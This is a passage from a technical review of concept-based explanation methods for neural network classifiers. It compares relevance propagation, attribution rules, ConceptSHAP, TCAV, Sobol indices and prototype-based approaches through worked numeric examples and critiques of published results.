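Achtibat and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a dog. The ordinary heatmap is brightest around the eye, but the channel for "fur" contributes more to the logit than the one for "eye". The eye covers few pixels, so its relevance is concentrated. If fur contributed 6 points over 3,000 pixels and the eye 2 points over 100, each eye pixel would be ten times as bright, even though fur contributed three times as much in total. The same happens with a photograph of a northern flicker, a type of woodpecker.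 The heatmap highlights the black eye and a red stripe on the head, but the channel relevances show that the dotted plumage mattered most. They named the channels by looking at example pictures that they chose by relevance instead of activation.

CRP can also trace a concept back to simpler ones, because it passes a channel's relevance down to channels in lower layers. In a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, one channel responds to animals on branches. CRP distributes that channel's relevance to lower channels for horizontal wood and brown, knobby surfaces, and to others for colourful feathers and threads.

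Negative relevance is especially informative when several concepts respond to the same thing. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels of a VGG-16 that all respond to buttons and keys. Their activation maps look alike, so someone who looked only at activations might merge them into one "button" concept. But in a photograph of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons have positive relevance and the one for keyboard layouts has negative relevance. In a photograph of a laptop, the signs are almost exactly reversed. The fourth channel, which responds to both shapes, has little relevance for either class but a lot for "typewriter keyboard". The example covers only two photographs and one cluster of channels, but it is enough to show that channels with similar activations can play different roles in a prediction.

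### The propagation rule affects the result

Dividing by z_j inflates relevance values when large positive and negative amounts nearly cancel. If a unit receives 10 and −9, then z_j is 1, and a relevance of 1 becomes 10 and −9 in the layer below. Over many layers, this amplification makes the heatmap noisy. LRP therefore has several alternative rules, which Achtibat and colleagues combine in their main experiments.

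In the fully connected layers near the output, the rule adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator to keep it away from zero. Most convolutional layers use a rule that counts only positive amounts. If two units contribute 10 and −9, the first gets the entire relevance of 1 and the second gets nothing. In the first convolutional layer, the rule divides relevance equally among all inputs, regardless of weights and activations, which smooths the final heatmap.

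The last two rules conserve the total, and the ε rule nearly does, but they divide it differently. In the example, the first unit's relevance is 10 under the basic rule and 1 under the positive-only rule. The basic rule follows the network's arithmetic more literally, but the main reason to use the combination is that it gives clearer pictures. The positive-only rule never reverses a sign, so the keyboard channel's negative relevance must arise in the fully connected layers above it. The rule also gives a channel in an early layer no relevance for suppressing another channel.

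### Insertion, occlusion and gradient-times-input

A more direct approach is to change the concepts and see what happens to the score. Kůr and colleagues define three rules of this kind. Let γ be the function that takes the concept parts v_1, …, v_n, rebuilds the activations from them, and runs the rest of the network to get the score. The baseline is the value of γ when every concept is at zero. The contribution of concept i is then:

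Insertion: γ(concept i alone) − baseline

Occlusion: γ(all concepts) − γ(all concepts except i)

Gradient-times-input: (the gradient of γ with respect to v_i) · v_i

Insertion adds one concept to an empty set, while occlusion removes one from the full set. Gradient-times-input multiplies the concept's current strength by how steeply the score changes with the concept at that strength.

If everything above the concepts is linear, the three rules agree. In that case γ has the form

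γ(v_1, …, v_n) = b + a_1 · v_1 + … + a_n · v_n

where the vectors a_i are fixed. Insertion leaves a_i · v_i once the baseline b is subtracted. In occlusion, b and the terms for the other concepts appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves a_i · v_i again. The gradient with respect to v_i is a_i everywhere, so the third rule gives the same product. In MCD, with the complement counted as one of the concepts, v_i is φ^i and a_i is w, so all three rules give exactly r^i. In the worked example, each gives 4, 3 and 2.

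Similar results appeared earlier for input features such as pixels. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that occlusion, gradient-times-input and LRP with the ε rule coincide on linear models. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) adds Shapley values, which come from game theory and average what each participant adds over every order in which the participants could join. In a linear model, a concept adds the same amount in any order, so averaging changes nothing. Vielhaben and colleagues make the same point about MCD's relevances.

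A single non-linear step can break the agreement. Suppose the network adds the three contributions (4 + 3 + 2 = 9), subtracts 6 and applies a ReLU, giving a score of 3. The baseline is zero, because the ReLU turns −6 into 0.

| Rule | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Complement | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Gradient-times-input | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |

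No single concept reaches the threshold of 6, so insertion gives them all zero. Without concept 1 or concept 2, the sum falls to 6 or below and the score drops to zero, so occlusion gives each of them 3. Gradient-times-input does not account for the threshold, because the slope is 1 at the photograph's activations. None of these methods gives contributions that add up to the actual score of 3.

The rules fail in a different way when concepts can replace each other. Suppose the score cannot exceed 1, and either the livery or the blue lights in a photograph would be enough to reach it. Insertion assigns 1 to each concept. Occlusion assigns 0 to each, because the score stays at 1 when either one is removed. Gradient-times-input also assigns 0 to each, because the score is flat at its maximum. Someone who saw only the occlusion results would wrongly conclude that neither concept mattered.

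A concept can have high relevance for a prediction even if removing it has little effect, because relevance measures how much the concept contributed to the output, while removal measures how much the output changes without it. Achtibat and colleagues describe a possible example in a network that classified a photograph of a safe. Several highly relevant channels responded to a watermark across the picture. When the researchers set the 20 most relevant of these channels to zero one after another, they found that the watermark helped the network but was not decisive for the correct class.

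LRP is more closely related to gradient-times-input than its description suggests. If we treat the −6 in the threshold example as a further input to the unit, z_j is 3, and LRP's basic rule assigns 4, 3 and 2 to the concepts and −6 to the constant. The concepts get the same scores as under gradient-times-input, and the constant accounts for the difference between their sum and the actual score. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) derives this match for networks with piecewise linear activations, provided the calculation includes the biases. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) stresses that the match holds only if the rule has no ε and the network has no non-linear steps other than ReLU and max pooling. In that paper's experiments on recurrent networks, which violate the second condition, LRP was more selective than gradient-times-input. CRP's preferred combination of rules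 violates the first condition, so its scores are not simply gradient-times-input scores.

Kůr and colleagues measured the gap between the sum of the concepts' contributions and the reconstructed logit under each of the three rules. They used a ResNet-50 and, for each of three random seeds, 25,000 ImageNet photographs, half to fit the concepts and half to test them. For four methods that rebuild the activations linearly, including PCA and non-negative factorisation, the typical gap was below 0.00002. They then rebuilt the activations with a small non-linear network. With 5 concepts at the last grid, the gap was 1.31 for insertion, 1.39 for occlusion and 0.10 for gradient-times-input. With 50 concepts, it grew to 3.49 for insertion and 4.20 for occlusion but fell to 0.06 for gradient-times-input. The paper also derives limits on the gap from how sharply γ curves.

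Gradient-times-input probably did so well because a ReLU network is linear between its thresholds, so slope times input recovers the output exactly, apart from the effect of the biases. In the threshold example, the bias is −6 and the rule is off by 6. The experiment also placed the non-linear step in the reconstruction rather than in the classifier's layers, so the gaps could be quite different for concepts from an early layer. Even a perfect sum would not show that each score is right, because errors of +1 for one concept and −1 for another would cancel.

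## How is a concept's importance for a whole class scored?

A concept's sample-level relevance changes from photograph to photograph, but a linear head uses the same weight vector w for a given class every time. Vielhaben and colleagues calculate class-level relevance from w alone. Other methods average sample-level scores over a class, count how often a concept raises the logit, or divide a completeness score among the concepts. These scores can rank two concepts in opposite orders. They also give each concept a single number per class, even if the network recognises members of the class in several ways.

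### Splitting the weight vector

MCD splits w just as it splits a feature vector, into one part per concept and one for the orthogonal complement:

w = w^1 + w^2 + … + w^n + w^⊥

The class-level relevance of concept l is the length |w^l|, usually divided by |w|. In the three-channel example, w is (2, 1, 1), concept 1 is the line through (1, 0, 0) and concept 2 is the line through (1, 1, 0). The parts of w are (1, 0, 0) for concept 1, (1, 1, 0) for concept 2 and (0, 0, 1) for the complement. Concept 2 ranks higher for the class because its part has a length of about 1.41, against 1 for concept 1. But for the photograph with φ = (3, 1, 2), concept 1 contributed more (4 points against 3) because the photograph activates it more strongly. In the police van example, the concept that Vielhaben and colleagues read as windows and livery both ranks first for the class and dominates the photograph's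 logit.

If concept 2 is replaced with the line through (0, 1, 0), concept 1 has to supply the whole first channel. Its part of w becomes (2, 0, 0), which doubles that part's length to 2, while the new concept 2's part has length 1. The ranking reverses and concept 1's contribution to the photograph's logit rises from 4 to 6, even though concept 1 is still the same line. A statement such as "tyres have a class-level relevance of 0.4" therefore means little without the rest of the list of concepts.

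Each unit of concept 1 adds 2 points both before and after the replacement, since an activation of 2 gave 4 points with the original list and an activation of 3 gives 6 with the new one. If the concepts are orthogonal, |w^l| is the most that one unit of concept l can add to the logit. If they are not, |w^l| can be lower than this maximum, as it was for concept 1 in the original list, or higher.

### Do the class-level scores add up?

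MCD's completeness score η is the share of the squared length of w that lies within the concepts:

η = 1 − |w^⊥|² / |w|²

In the example, |w|² is 6 and the complement accounts for 1, so η is 5/6, or about 0.83, for both lists. For orthogonal concepts, the squares of the values |w^l|/|w| add up to η by Pythagoras' theorem. In the orthogonal list, 4/6 + 1/6 = 5/6. A concept with |w^l|/|w| = 0.5 therefore covers a quarter of the class's squared weight. Vielhaben and colleagues write that the unsquared values add up to η, but in the orthogonal list these are about 0.82 and 0.41, which add up to 1.22, and a completeness score cannot exceed 1.

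For concepts at other angles, even the squares fall short or overshoot. In the original list they are 1/6 and 2/6, a total of 3/6. The missing 2/6 comes from the cross term in

|w|² = |w^1|² + |w^2|² + |w^⊥|² + 2 w^1 · w^2

The cross term belongs to both concepts together, so the squared lengths alone do not show how to divide it.

Vielhaben and colleagues argue that the lengths are still informative because the angles between the subspaces limit the cross terms. These limits do not hold in general. For another class, with the weight vector (0, 1, 1), the parts are (−1, 0, 0) for concept 1 and (1, 1, 0) for concept 2. The two concepts' lines meet at 45 degrees, but these parts point 135 degrees apart, so the cross term is −2. The published formula uses 45 degrees and gives |w|² = 6, but the actual value is 2. The part for concept 1 also has a length of 1, although concept 1 can never change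 the logit because the class gives the first channel no weight.

Replacing |w^l|² with the dot product w^l · w would solve both problems. It splits the cross term equally, so the shares for the original class are 2/6 and 3/6, which add up to η. For the class (0, 1, 1), it gives concept 1 a share of zero. MCD already uses this calculation for sample-level relevance; here w takes the place of the photograph's feature vector. However, shares could then be negative, which would make them harder to read as percentages.

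### ConceptSHAP: dividing completeness among the concepts

Yeh and colleagues start from a completeness score and calculate how much each concept adds to it. Their method, ConceptSHAP, uses Shapley values. If the list has m concepts, the score of concept i is

s_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ η(S with i) − η(S) ]

where S runs over every subset of the other concepts, including the empty one. The second bracket is the gain in completeness when concept i joins S. The first is the probability that exactly the concepts in S come before i if all m join in random order. So s_i is the average gain from adding concept i, over all possible orders.

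The formula works with any completeness score, including MCD's. In the example's original list, concept 1 alone covers 4/6 of the squared length of w, concept 2 alone covers 4.5/6, and together they cover 5/6. Concept 1 therefore adds 4/6 if it comes first and 0.5/6 if it comes second, an average of 0.375. Concept 2 adds 4.5/6 if it comes first and 1/6 if it comes second, an average of about 0.458. The two scores add up to 5/6. With the orthogonal list, each concept adds the same amount in either order, so the Shapley values are the squared shares, 4/6 and 1/6.

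Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores of all concepts add up to the completeness of the whole list.
- Symmetry: two concepts that add the same amount to every subset get the same score.
- Dummy: a concept that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- Additivity: if a completeness score is a weighted sum of two others, each concept's score is the same weighted sum of its scores under those two.

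Yeh and colleagues define completeness by how much of the network's accuracy above chance they can recover from the concepts alone. To score a concept for one class, they calculate the accuracy only on validation examples from that class, then apply the same Shapley formula. By additivity, a concept's overall score is the average of its per-class scores, weighted by the number of examples in each class.

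Because ConceptSHAP uses subsets of concepts, it can detect concepts that matter only in combination. Suppose a network predicts a class when exactly one of two independent concepts is present, and each concept is present in half of the inputs. The class is then equally likely whether a given concept is present or absent, but the two concepts together determine the prediction. ConceptSHAP gives each concept half of the completeness. Yeh and colleagues point out that the TCAV score, which relies on slopes, might miss both.

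However, the number of subsets doubles with each added concept. Four concepts have 16 subsets and 53 have about 9 quadrillion, so the scores for a list that long can only be estimates.

### Animals and film reviews

Yeh and colleagues tested ConceptSHAP on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with 26,905 for training and 2,965 for evaluation. The Inception-V3 network they used had an accuracy of about 90%. They searched for 70 concepts and removed near-duplicates, defined as pairs of unit vectors with a dot product above 0.95, which left 53 concepts.

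Because the search covered all classes at once, it found concepts that several animals share. One responds to grass and scores highly for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Another responds to oval heads with large, round, black eyes and is important for rabbits, squirrels and weasels. A third responds to more rectangular heads and is important for bobcats, lions, leopards, tigers, antelopes and gorillas. Grass is background, so its high score may mean the network would be worse at recognising rabbits indoors. The paper displays only concepts whose example patches are very similar to the concept vector, and the remaining concepts may be harder to recognise.

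The second experiment used 37,500 film reviews for training and 12,500 for testing. The network correctly classified about 90% of the test reviews as positive or negative. Each concept was a direction in the activations for ten consecutive words. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97.

To check the concepts, the researchers took the 500 passages closest to each one, picked five at random, and added them to the end of every test review. Without these additions, the network's average score was 0.516, where higher means more positive.

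| Concept | Typical words | ConceptSHAP | Average score after the additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not, even, doesn't | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | love, good, character | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, wonderful, perfect | 0.141 | 0.678 |

All four additions shift the prediction in the expected direction, which is good evidence that the network responds to these patterns. But the sizes of the shifts don't match the ConceptSHAP ranking. Concept 2 has the highest ConceptSHAP score, yet concept 1 shifts the prediction almost three times as far. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 helps with mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses. Concept 4 has the lowest ConceptSHAP score but the second-largest effect. An openly enthusiastic phrase can shift a prediction a lot but add little to accuracy, for example if the other concepts are enough for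 the network to classify most enthusiastic reviews correctly.

The published ConceptSHAP scores also add up to only 0.90, although the efficiency axiom requires them to sum to the reported completeness of 0.97. The difference may come from how the researchers estimated the scores.

### Signs, variance and averages

Kim and colleagues note that the TCAV score could use the size of a concept's effects instead of counting the positive ones. *α-TCAV* (2026) interprets scores near 1, 0.5 and 0 as mostly positive, neutral and mostly negative influence. "Neutral" can be misleading, because a concept that strongly raises the logit for half the photographs and strongly lowers it for the other half also scores 0.5.

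In the layer directly before a linear head, the TCAV score contains even less information. The slope of the logit along a concept direction c is w · c for every photograph, so the concept raises the logit in all of them or in none, and a single concept vector can score only 1 or 0. Values in between appear only after averaging the scores of several vectors trained with different random pictures, a procedure that *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes.

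Averaging doesn't help if the training procedure consistently finds the wrong direction. The direction that best separates pictures with a concept from pictures without it may differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that concept vectors from support vector machines, a common kind of linear classifier, can produce arbitrary TCAV scores. For a "wing" concept in a VGG-16, noise in the vector made the overall influence look negative when it should have been positive.

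CRAFT measures importance by variance. Fel and colleagues randomly change the amounts of all concepts in the activations and record how much the network's output Y varies. The total Sobol index of concept i is

E[ Var(Y | all concepts except i) ] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when every concept except i is fixed. It includes the effect of concept i alone and in combination with others. In the network that requires exactly one of two concepts, changing either concept always changes the output, so both indices are 1. They add up to 2, whereas the Shapley values add up to 1. An index also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a concept supports the class or counts against it.

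The 2025 thesis *Sparks of Explainability* reports that Sobol indices gave better estimates of concept importance in tests where researchers removed or restored concepts on more than 100,000 images. The thesis presents CRAFT as its own method, so these tests are not independent.

A simpler approach is to average the sample-level scores. *ConEx* (2026) sums the attribution of a concept, such as "blue eyes", over all locations in a photograph, then takes the mean over all photographs of a class, such as "siberian husky". Unlike the length |w^l|, this average keeps the sign and reflects how often the concept occurs.

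The three-channel example shows how much these scores can differ. Suppose every photograph of the class has the feature vector (3, 1, 2). For the Sobol indices, an independent random factor between 0 and 1 multiplies each of the two concept parts, while the complement stays fixed. The last two columns use the line through (0, 1, 0) as concept 2.

| Score | Concept 1, original list | Concept 2, original list | Concept 1, new list | Concept 2, new list |
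|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the part of w | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 1 |
| Shapley value of MCD's η | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| TCAV score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Average relevance | 4 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

With the original list, the length and the Shapley value put concept 2 first, the Sobol index and the average put concept 1 first, and TCAV gives a tie. All five are correct calculations for the same network. The length and this Shapley value depend only on the weights, so they describe which concepts the head would respond to if they occurred. The Sobol index and the average also depend on how strongly the concepts occur in photographs of the class. Papers often call all five scores "importance", so a ranking is hard to interpret unless the paper states which one it used.

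### What an average hides

Suppose blue lights add 10 points to the logit of one in ten police vans and nothing to the others, while windows add 1 point to every van. Both concepts have an average relevance of 1. A high average can come from a few photographs with very large contributions, although *ConEx* takes it to mean that a concept contributes consistently.

*Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) calculates a concept's relevance to a single image and to a whole class from the same scores. Its method, CONE-SHAP, cuts photographs into segments and groups them into concepts, as ACE does, then estimates a Shapley value for each segment. Photographs have too many segments to use the full Shapley formula, so the method considers only a segment's neighbours, which are the segments that touch it or belong to the same concept. In the experiments, it sampled five neighbours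 per segment.

The class-level score of a concept is the average over its segments, so photographs without the concept don't count. In the van example, this gives 10 for the blue lights and 1 for the windows. This average measures how much a concept matters when it is present. An average over all the photographs in the class is better for measuring how much the concept matters to the class overall.

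For the class "jeep", bodies, windows, number plates and wheels all ranked highly. The front window was the most important concept in one photograph, but in another it was not visible and the body was most important. A class-level score would give the front window the same importance in both photographs.

Li and colleagues also tested whether their class-level ranking identified concepts that the network depends on. For 20 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, removing the top concept in this ranking reduced an Inception-V3's accuracy to 34%, while removing ACE's top concept, selected by TCAV, reduced it to 61%. Removing five concepts reduced accuracy to 5% and 18%, respectively. Ranking concepts by how much the logit dropped when each segment was hidden did nearly as well, with 35% after one removal and 8% after five. Most of the advantage over ACE therefore seems to come from measuring the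 size of each segment's effect, and only a little from the Shapley values.

Networks can also compensate for a missing concept. In *MACE*, Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues (2020) train a small additional network to find ten concepts per class and estimate a relevance for each, which they also average over the photographs of the class. When they masked an animal's ear, the class probabilities hardly changed, because the network could recognise the animal from other concepts. Vielhaben and colleagues object that the relevances in MACE and ConceptSHAP rely on an approximation of the original network, while MCD uses the network's own weights. This is an advantage of MCD, but it doesn't make a single number per concept a better summary of a varied class.

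### PCX: several strategies for one class

Suppose concept A adds 8 points and concept B adds none in half the photographs of a class, and the reverse is true in the other half. Both concepts average 4 points, but no photograph has that combination. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, propose Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX) to find groups like these two halves.

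PCX first calculates the relevance of every concept for every training photograph of a class. Dreyer and colleagues treat each channel as a concept and use layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind CRP. Each photograph becomes a vector ν with one relevance per channel. PCX then fits a Gaussian mixture to the vectors of the class:

p(ν) = λ_1 N(μ_1, Σ_1) + λ_2 N(μ_2, Σ_2) + …

Each term N describes a bell-shaped cloud of points centred at μ_i. The matrix Σ_i describes how widely the cloud spreads in each direction and which relevances rise and fall together. The weights λ_i add up to 1 and give the share of the class in each cloud. Dreyer and colleagues interpret a cloud as a prediction strategy, a typical combination of concepts that the network uses for the class. They call its centre a prototype, but it differs from a concept prototype, which illustrates one concept. To display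 the centre, they show the training photograph closest to it.

The mixture gives each new photograph a likelihood, which is low if the network uses an unusual combination of concepts for the class. The difference ν − μ_i shows which concepts the network relies on more or less than usual. One photograph of a flamingo had a slightly low likelihood. It was closest to a strategy for flamingos standing in water, but water contributed more than usual and the colour red less.

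For hens, the strategies corresponded to different types of hen, and for ice bears to different habitats. Strategies for other classes revealed problems in ImageNet. The class "tiger cat" included a group of tigers, and "passenger car", which means a railway carriage, included buses. The main strategy for "carton" relied on a grey Chinese watermark that covers the whole picture. A cluster of unusual carton images contained cats, and the network used cat features to support the prediction "carton". When the mixture included more strategies, one of them corresponded to these cat images, which an average over all cartons would hardly have shown.

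Dreyer and colleagues compared relevance vectors with activation vectors on groups of eight related animal classes. They used one strategy per class and assigned each held-out photograph to the nearest strategy. Depending on the network, 56% to 71% of assignments were correct with relevances and 25% to 42% with average activations. Relevance vectors were also better at detecting photographs from other classes in the same family. They scored 71 to 83 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, while average activations scored 56 to 61. Relevance leaves out features that are present but don't affect the prediction, which probably makes the classes easier to separate.

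PCX can also detect photographs from a completely different source. For networks trained on 200 species of bird, it scored 98.0 on average on the same scale, compared with 92.0 for a standard method that uses the network's highest class probability. Energy, a dedicated detection method, was slightly better than PCX for networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a small collection of pictures in ten classes. PCX has the advantage that one can examine its failures. For example, it accepted one unrelated, blurry picture as a typical "Windsor tie" because the network had learned to associate blur with that class, which shows that a prediction can be typical of a class even when the reason for it is bad.

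The analyst chooses the number of strategies, so finding several clouds doesn't establish how many strategies the network has. When Dreyer and colleagues increased the number, the strategies matched the data better but changed more between subsets of it. The spread matrices are also unreliable when a class has few photographs.

In *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) applied PCX to drone images of a flood. One of their networks, trained on 435 images, finds cars. With the number of strategies set to four, they found one each for white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. The blurry cars made up 11% of the training examples, and the cosine similarity between their relevance vector and the average for all cars was −0.98, so the two pointed in almost opposite directions. The overall average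 would have been badly wrong for that group. Heydari and colleagues suggest warning users when a new detection falls into it, because such detections are less reliable.

The analysis of a second network, which marks flooded areas, used ten strategies. Some matched long, narrow floods, one matched flooded plains and another matched small floods at street level. Two of the ten probably contained atypical cases.

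In one image the car detector mistook a roof window for a white car. The concept "white vehicle side windows" contributed far more than it does in the nearest strategy, and PCX flagged the detection as an outlier. A class-level score cannot catch this kind of error, because side windows are a good reason to detect a car. Heydari and colleagues call their work a pilot study and illustrate outlier detection with only this case. They do not report how many of the detector's other mistakes PCX would flag, or how many correct detections it would flag.

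## What do the most strongly activated inputs show about a concept?

A relevance score belongs to a channel, direction or subspace, which has no name of its own. Vielhaben and colleagues named one of their police van concepts "blue lights" based on its concept prototypes, the photographs that activate it most strongly. Prototypes help people predict what else will activate a concept, but they show only the most strongly activating inputs from one collection. Even a random direction in a network can have top examples that seem to share a meaning. A name based on prototypes is therefore a guess that needs testing on other inputs.

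### How MCD chooses prototypes

MCD scores each test photograph for a concept by the highest value in the concept's activation map:

score = max |φ^l_xy| over all locations (x, y)

Vielhaben and colleagues sort the test photographs by this score and show the top few for each concept (three in the police van example). They overlay each photograph with the concept's activation map, which leaves the most active regions clear and covers the rest. Without the map, a viewer could easily mistake something else in the photograph for the concept.

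Ranking photographs by their highest activation favours small, intense patterns. In the toy layer with four channels, suppose the blue lights in one photograph produce the part (0, 0, 9, 9) at a single location, while another photograph has (0, 0, 1, 1) at twenty locations. The lengths are about 12.7 and 1.4, so the first photograph ranks higher. If the score were the sum of the lengths over all locations, the second would rank higher, with about 28.

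Achtibat and colleagues found that what a concept appears to mean can depend on whether inputs are ranked by summed or maximum activation. One channel of a VGG-16 matters most for classes such as "reef coral" and "scuba diver". The photographs with the highest summed activation show sea scenes, but those with the highest activation at one location mostly show the legs of long-haired dogs. For a channel that matters most for "bow-tie", the photographs with the highest maximum activation show ties, while those with the highest sum show round shapes and the colour orange. Water can fill a picture but a tie covers only a small part of it, and nobody knows the size of a concept in advance, so it is worth looking at both rankings.

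The order of the steps in the paper suggests that MCD scales the feature vectors within each photograph before the ranking uses them. If so, a dim light and a bright one get the same score whenever each is the strongest pattern in its photograph. The prototypes would then show where a concept dominates a picture rather than where it is strongest.

### Different inputs can get the same score

The ranking uses length and ignores direction, so different inputs can tie, as (3, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0, 0) would for the toy layer's tyre concept. An average MCD concept has 44 dimensions, so it can contain 44 perpendicular patterns with the same score, and the top three photographs might all show the same one.

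Each class has a single weight vector w, so a concept can vary in at least 43 of the 44 dimensions without changing that class's logit. A photograph can therefore become a prototype because of variation that has no effect on the logit for "police van".

When concepts overlap, a concept's prototypes can lack its pattern altogether. In the three-channel example, a photograph with φ = (0, 4, 0) activates concept 1 only because concept 1 has to cancel part of concept 2. Its activation is 4, twice as high as for the earlier photograph with φ = (3, 1, 2), although the first channel is 0 and the relevance is −8. An analyst who saw only the activation ranking would present this photograph as the better example of concept 1.

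Sorting the examples by direction before showing them would reduce these problems. Achtibat and colleagues describe an older method, Multifaceted Feature Visualization, that projects the network's activations for the example images into two dimensions and clusters the images with k-means. An analyst could cluster MCD's concept parts in a similar way and show a few photographs from each cluster. For a tyre concept, this might separate side views of tyres from front views, or reveal that half the examples have nothing to do with tyres.

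### Patches, segments and words

A whole photograph contains much more than one concept, so Yeh and colleagues show patches instead. They rank the patches by the dot product between the concept's direction and each patch's feature vector, after scaling the feature vector to length 1. If several of the top patches come from the same photograph, they show only the highest-ranked one. Their training procedure also pushes each concept's direction toward its nearest patches. This makes the examples more coherent, so their coherence is partly a product of the method and only weak evidence about the network.

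Even a patch can mislead viewers about what a channel responds to. Achtibat and colleagues first crop each example to the region that could have influenced the most active location, then use CRP to find the pixels responsible and black out the rest. In one set of examples, the channel responds to stripes on a bird's breast and hair-like sparks in a picture of a drilling machine, but a red spot on the bird's head and a blue spark elsewhere on the machine stand out. The researchers admit in a footnote that these features had distracted them too.

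HU-MCD shows segments with the outlines of objects or their parts, which Grobrügge and colleagues tested in a user study. The outlines show clearly which object is meant, but less clearly which of its properties matters. *ConceptScope* (2025) argues that HU-MCD typically finds broad concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky", and struggles with textures, colours and subtypes. *ConceptScope* uses sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct activations by combining a few features from a large dictionary. It reports separate features for commercial airplanes, military aircraft and jets, and for planes that are landing or flying. The criticism comes from the paper on a competing method, but it is plausible because a red car and a blue car have the same outline.

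For text, Yeh and colleagues count the words in the 500 ten-word passages closest to each concept, leaving out very common words such as "the". These counts depend less on a few extreme examples than three photographs do, and they show how well a name fits. For the most negative of the four film-review concepts, "worst" appears 168 times. For the concept with words like "love" and "good", the most frequent word is "movies", which appears only 19 times. The negative concept has a clear theme, but the evidence for labelling the other one "positive" is much weaker.

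### Ranking by relevance instead of activation

A network may respond strongly to an input without using that response in its prediction. Achtibat and colleagues therefore propose Relevance Maximization, which ranks inputs by how much a concept contributes to a prediction. They run CRP on each photograph for a chosen class, such as the correct one, and add up the channel's relevance over all locations. They then use the photographs with the highest totals as examples of the concept.

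The two rankings can differ. For example, suppose a unit computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) from two channels, and its output is the class score.

| Photograph | Activation of x₁ | Activation of x₂ | Score | Relevance of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In photograph A, the second channel outweighs the first, so the unit outputs zero and has no relevance to pass back. In B, LRP's basic rule gives the first channel a relevance of 3/2 × 2 = 3 and the second −1/2 × 2 = −1. Ranking by relevance therefore makes B the better example of the first channel, even though the channel is more active in A.

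Achtibat and colleagues found an example of this in a VGG-16, where the photographs that most activate one channel show brightly coloured cars and coarse-surfaced vegetables. Of the ten classes with the highest average activation, eight are road vehicles and the other two are "banana" and "artichoke". But the channel is most relevant for "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile", so the network seems to use it for the colour grey and scaly skin. In the alligator photograph that ranks first by relevance, the channel has 5.1% of its layer's total relevance, the second-highest share. In the ambulance photograph that ranks first by activation, it has 0.8% and comes 27th.

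The relevance ranking can also expose a flaw in the training data. Another channel is most active for thin white lines, such as spider webs and whiskers, but its most relevant examples mostly show writing. This is one of the channels that responded to the watermark on the photograph of a safe. The researchers looked up the other classes for which it was relevant and found similar watermarks on photographs of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. The network also uses the channel for a puma's whiskers, so the name "white lines" was not wrong, but the activation ranking alone would not have revealed the watermarks.

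It is harder to judge how common such differences are. In the VGG-16, the sets of top examples from the two rankings overlapped by less than 0.3 on average, where 1 would mean identical sets. A small overlap doesn't always mean a different concept, because thousands of photographs may contain red stripes and two rankings can pick different ones. Achtibat and colleagues also show that switching between the sum and the maximum changes the relevance examples less than the activation examples. This stability doesn't prove that people understand a channel better with the relevance examples. Participants in the border experiment saw those examples together with CRP's heatmaps, so its result can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the heatmaps.

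Relevance Maximization cannot show a concept that the network detects but does not use for any class. Its results also depend on how the propagation rule divides the score. Achtibat and colleagues suggest looking at both sets of examples. MCD could provide both without extra training, by sorting photographs by r^l as well as by length, but Vielhaben and colleagues use only activation.

If the examples are too varied for a viewer to see what they share, one can rank them separately for each class. For one channel, this gives strawberries, ambulances with red stripes, and hens with red combs and wattles. The shared red is much easier to spot in these groups than in a mixed set.

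### Can people predict activations from examples?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether example images help people predict what activates a channel. They used Inception V1, an older image classifier, and photographs from ImageNet. Participants saw pictures that activated a channel very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. In the first experiment, ten people were right 92% of the time when the examples were photographs. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, generated by an algorithm to activate the channel as much as possible. Without examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

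A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and lay people. With a single strongly activating example, accuracy was 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic images. Nine examples tended to work better than one, and adding weakly activating pictures also tended to help. In the first experiment, people did about as well on randomly chosen channels as on channels selected for being easy to interpret, so the result doesn't depend on a few easily interpreted ones.

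This is the best evidence here that top examples are informative, but the task was deliberately easy. Borowski and colleagues took the two new photographs from opposite extremes of the activation range to estimate how helpful the examples could be at best. In practice, an analyst often has to judge photographs from the middle of the range. A person could also choose correctly by matching overall appearance, such as picking the only picture with grass in it, without knowing whether the channel responds to the grass's colour or its texture.

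People may also agree on a meaning that has little to do with the prediction. Yeh and colleagues made pictures with up to 15 kinds of shape, only five of which determined the labels. They asked 20 people to look at the ten nearest patches for each of five concepts and name the shape they shared. With a version of ACE adapted to patches, each person gave the most common answer for an average of 4.6 of the five concepts, but people found only three of the five shapes that mattered. With the researchers' own method, they found all five. The groups were small, with eight people per method, and real photographs are far less tidy than these pictures.

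### The rest of the activation range

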